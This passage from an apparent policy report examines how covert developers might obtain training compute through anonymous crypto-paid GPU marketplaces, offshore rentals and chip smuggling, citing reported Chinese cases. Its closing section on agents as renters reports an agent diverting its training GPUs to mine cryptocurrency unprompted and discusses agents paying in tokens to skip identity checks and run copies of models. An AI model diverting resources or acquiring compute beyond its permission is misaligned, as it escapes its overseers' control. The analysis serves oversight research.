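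Which argument is stronger depends on the size of the run. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost $2 million to $5 million, which many start-ups could spend on computing without surprising their bank, so Kryś and colleagues have the stronger case at that size. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $205 million, or $1.5 billion if scattered. Few organisations could raise that much, and it would be hard to do so without investors, lenders or auditors asking what the money was for.

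## Whether a covert developer would choose this route

Even if all five premises held, a covert developer might ignore GPU marketplaces because other sources of computing power are easier to use. The best evidence comes from Chinese AI companies, which US export controls have kept from importing Nvidia's most advanced chips since 2022. They have tried many ways around the restrictions, including renting chips with cryptocurrency.

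### The servers in Brisbane

Raffaele Huang's *China's AI Engineers Are Secretly Accessing Banned Nvidia Chips* (Wall Street Journal, 26 August 2024) describes such rentals. Law in Action's *US-China Locked in Perpetual Cat and Mouse Game* reprints parts of the article. Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for servers with H100 chips. In June 2024 his company put more than 300 of the servers into a data centre in Brisbane, Australia. Three weeks later, a company in Beijing began using them.

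Aw and others used platforms based on *smart contracts*, agreements whose terms are recorded on a public blockchain. The contracts identified the parties only by strings of letters and numbers, and the buyer paid in cryptocurrency. Aw said that even he might not know who the buyer was. He and others also said that Chinese companies often rented through subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere.

A longer Hebrew version, Globes' *בסין משתמשים בשבבי אנבידיה למרות סנקציות שהטיל הבית הלבן*, includes a second case. Joseph Tse had worked for a Shanghai start-up that could not rent from Amazon's cloud service. The start-up turned to a decentralised GPU service, which set up more than 400 H100 servers in a California data centre to help train its model. Tse found the service similar to Amazon's but riskier. He worried that flaws in the blockchain system could let someone steal code and data, and that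 it would be hard to hold anyone responsible. The start-up used the service because the company had few other options.

The article also covers Edge Matrix Computing, a company founded in 2022 that had connected more than 3,000 GPUs to its network, including some subject to US export controls. Customers paid for access in the company's own token. Edge Matrix was asking investors to buy H100s and install them together in a data centre for heavier training work, and it said large customers could pay less than $2 per H100-hour.

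These rentals were big enough for serious training. The article gives only server counts, but if each server had the usual eight GPUs, there were about 2,400 H100s in Brisbane and 3,200 in California. At 40% of peak speed, the Brisbane servers could perform 10^24 FLOP in 12 days and 10^25 in four months.

Both groups of servers were together in one data centre, however, so they are evidence for anonymous payment but not for scattered training. Globes explains that decentralised networks usually couldn't train large models, so operators such as Aw built larger clusters in one place, often with a particular customer in mind. Aw's investors also paid for new servers, so his success doesn't show that someone could rent 2,400 H100s from hosts who already own them.

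The buyers were less anonymous than they appear from the contracts. The newspaper reported that the Brisbane customer was in Beijing, and Aw described his next customer as a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. Someone who builds a cluster for a particular customer usually has to discuss it with the customer or a representative, so an investigator might have learned more by interviewing Aw than by examining the blockchain.

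### What has happened since

In 2024 some sellers treated anonymity as an advantage. *China Gains Secret Access To Nvdia Microchips By Renting Computers* (Shedlock, 2024) quotes the Journal's finding that io.net's user guide advertised that it had no know-your-customer checks. At least three decentralised GPU companies at a Singapore trade fair that June said they had Chinese customers. Bloomingbit's later trade article *EMC, Recognized as Layer 1 for AI and Decentralized GPU* presented Chinese developers under US restrictions as "hidden demand" for such services.

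Despite this demand, Edge Matrix's token had fallen 99.9% from its February 2024 peak by about March 2026, according to CoinMarketCap's *Edge Matrix Chain price*, which uses the project's new name. All the tokens in circulation were worth about 55 million yen, or roughly $350,000. At $2 an hour each, 2,400 H100s cost about $115,000 a day, so $350,000 would rent a cluster the size of Aw's for about three days. As with AKT, hosts would offset some of the demand by selling their tokens, but a buyer on this scale would probably still drive up the token's price.

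The law has also changed since lawyers told the Journal in 2024 that the buyers, sellers and middlemen were breaking no laws. Aw defended his next deal by saying, "Legally speaking, they are Singapore companies." That defence no longer works for large rentals abroad, because the November export rule covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Katten notes that the rule also covers customers who train models for companies in the restricted countries. Under the rule, 2,400 H100s are more than three times the limit.

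### Rentals through ordinary companies

Chinese companies have rented far more computing power through conventional deals than through any token platform described here. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, got access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in Jakarta. According to Tom's Hardware, summarising a November 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation, Nvidia sold the chips to the server maker Aivres, and an Indonesian company operated them. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal.

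Williams (2026), in *US House moves to extend AI chip export controls to the cloud*, values the deal at about $100 million. The 2,300 GPUs are equivalent, by the measure in the November rule, to about 5,200 H100s, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in about eight weeks.

The largest Chinese technology companies have gone much further. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to use 36,000 Blackwell GPUs in Malaysia that Aolani Cloud would own. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* values the hardware at about $2.5 billion and reports that Nvidia had no objection. At the efficiency assumed so far, this cluster could perform 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. Tencent arranged to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals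 for China*.

Gardizy reports in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that ByteDance rented Nvidia's best chips from Oracle inside the United States, which the export controls did not prevent.

Companies have also trained important models on rented hardware. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* cites Financial Times sources who said the two companies did part of the training for their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The links between the GPUs were comparable to those at leading American AI companies.

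Some customers took more trouble to avoid sending data over the internet. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which would take about 15 days to send at 500 megabits a second. The engineers loaded the data onto about 300 servers that their employer had rented, and planned to take the finished model home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the report, according to Fortune (2025). The employer still chose servers in one data centre, where staff could see the visitors.

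### Buying the chips instead

A developer can also buy hardware, which avoids the risk that a host will notice the training. For a Chinese company that wants the most advanced Nvidia chips, this often means smuggling. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* reports a $120 million order from an electric appliance company in eastern China for 300 servers with eight H100s each. Renting the same number of H100s at $2.95 per GPU-hour would cost about $62 million a year, so the purchase would take nearly two years to pay off, not counting electricity and staff.

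The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek reportedly used smuggled Blackwell chips to develop a model. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), middlemen first installed the chips in data centres in countries that allowed their sale, then dismantled the servers once they had passed inspection and shipped them to China. Passing an inspection therefore doesn't guarantee that the chips will stay in the data centre.

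It is hard to tell how common smuggling is. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth only about $13.4 million in total, but C4ADS warns that public records almost certainly miss many others.

Less powerful chips offer a legal alternative. ByteDance and other companies found in early tests that they could train small models on large numbers of RTX Pro 5500s, desktop GPUs that comply with US export rules. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips* reports that each is expected to cost about $11,000 and that orders exceed 10 million. Nvidia plans to make only 6 million over the next one to two years, and Beijing may not let companies buy them in bulk.

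### How the routes compare

The first row of the table uses the estimate from the section on GPU supply, because the known rentals through token platforms were not scattered. The other rows use reported cases.

| Route | Scale | Cost | Connection between machines | Who may know the customer | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered GPUs from marketplaces | About 790 H100s to match a 10^24 FLOP run | About $5 million for 90 days | Internet | The exchange that sold the tokens | Many hosts have no duty to identify renters |
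| One cluster through a token platform | More than 300 servers in Brisbane and 400 in California | Less than $2 per H100-hour at Edge Matrix in 2024 | Within one data centre | The broker | Lawful in 2024, according to lawyers; a large rental abroad to a Chinese company now needs a licence |
| Medium-sized company rental | About 2,300 Blackwell GPUs for INF Tech | Deal worth about $100 million | Within one data centre | The data centre's operator | Same |
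| Large company rental | 36,000 GPUs planned for ByteDance; 100,000 for Tencent | $2.5 billion of hardware for ByteDance | Within large data centres | The operator, and Nvidia in ByteDance's case | Same |
| Smuggled chips | An order for 2,400 H100s | $120 million | The buyer's choice | Smugglers and middlemen | Violates US export controls |
| Desktop chips | Small models in early tests | About $11,000 per chip | Improvised clusters | The seller | Complies with US export controls |

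Scattered rentals are a poor choice for a company that has enough money and doesn't need to hide the training itself. They cost more and take more work, and the evidence that they can support training runs above 10^24 FLOP is weak. Chinese companies have mostly preferred large clusters, even when they had to identify themselves.

A company may have to pay more because it is Chinese. Under one proposal, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, would have paid 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. But even if a company's whole bill rose by 50%, a 10^24 FLOP run in one data centre would cost about $3 million, while a scattered run that produced an equally good model would cost $5 million. At 10^25 FLOP, the two would cost $30 million and $88 million.

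### Whether tighter rules would change the choice

These companies chose ordinary rentals while they were legal, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do if every large data centre had to turn them away. That has become more likely, partly because of the November rule. Nvidia has also reportedly told cloud companies to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. It requires Southeast Asian companies that want to become official cloud partners to use its tracking software.

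Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on 12 November, days before the new rule, that some Chinese companies were contacting data centres abroad to reserve GPUs in anticipation of the restrictions. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have since told investors that they expect Chinese developers to rely more on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Neither article mentions a move to token marketplaces, but a company that wanted to hide such a move would be unlikely to announce it.

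The rule also allows rentals below its limit, which are large enough for a 10^24 FLOP training run in one data centre. A company could do such a run without spreading the work across sites or hiding its name.

A ban on large training runs would change the comparison more, since developers from every country would have to hide the computation. An open lease for 36,000 GPUs would be one of the first things inspectors asked about, so a developer might accept the extra cost of scattered training. Smuggled or previously purchased chips would be a competing option, because their owner would not have to trust any host.

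### Who would still prefer to pay in tokens

Sanctioned companies and people have a stronger reason to use token payments than ByteDance does. ByteDance is not on the US Entity List, which names organisations subject to special export restrictions, so its rentals did not automatically raise concerns. A company on that list may have more trouble finding a data centre, and an American host is not allowed to deal with anyone on the Treasury's blocking list. The BitPay case showed that people in Iran and North Korea could pay merchants in cryptocurrency despite sanctions. Those were ordinary purchases, though, and a government under sanctions may find it easier to use its own data centres or a front company.

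Criminal groups may already hold cryptocurrency that they can't easily exchange for dollars without identifying themselves. Spending it directly on GPU rental avoids the exchange. A group that had stolen tens of millions of dollars could afford a 10^24 FLOP training run. Criminals are also used to renting servers, as they did from Aeza and Zservers.

It is less clear what such a group would gain from pretraining its own model, since it could download an existing one and adapt it for much less. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another billion word fragments takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 290 H100-hours, which costs less than $900 at $2.95 an hour. A small marketplace could easily supply the GPUs, and the payment would look like thousands of others. Adapting an existing model is a more plausible criminal use of token rentals than a large training run, but it would fall below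 every compute threshold discussed here.

Small research groups and start-ups below the frontier are the most natural customers. A run of 10^23 FLOP in one place needs only four eight-GPU H100 servers for 90 days and costs about $205,000. Tse's former employer used a token platform because a large cloud company had turned it away, and other small companies might use one because of price or availability. Most would have nothing to hide, and they matter to oversight mainly because their rentals make it harder to recognise a covert developer who starts small.

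### AI agents as renters

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, can hold the keys to a wallet. Akash lets software place orders and accept bids. When agents rent machines there today, a person or company presumably supplies the money in most cases.

RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests some of the skills an agent would need to obtain computing power on its own. The models the institute tested could start machines at cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Newer models are much more capable, so these results probably understate what agents can do now. The results also suggest that token payment could matter more to an agent than to a company, because it can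 remove the identity check, which was one of the hardest steps for the models.

An agent may not need to rent anything if it can misuse machines it already has access to. In a technical report from the end of 2025, researchers at Alibaba said that ROME, an agent they were training, had diverted some of its training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The incident did not involve a marketplace or an attempt to train another model.

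Money is a further obstacle to a large training run. An agent acting without its developer's permission would need at least $2 million for 10^24 FLOP at current prices, and more if it scattered the work. Running an existing model is far cheaper. One server with eight H100s costs about $17,000 a month and has enough memory to run many openly available models, so the agent could afford to run copies of a model long before it could afford to train a large new one.
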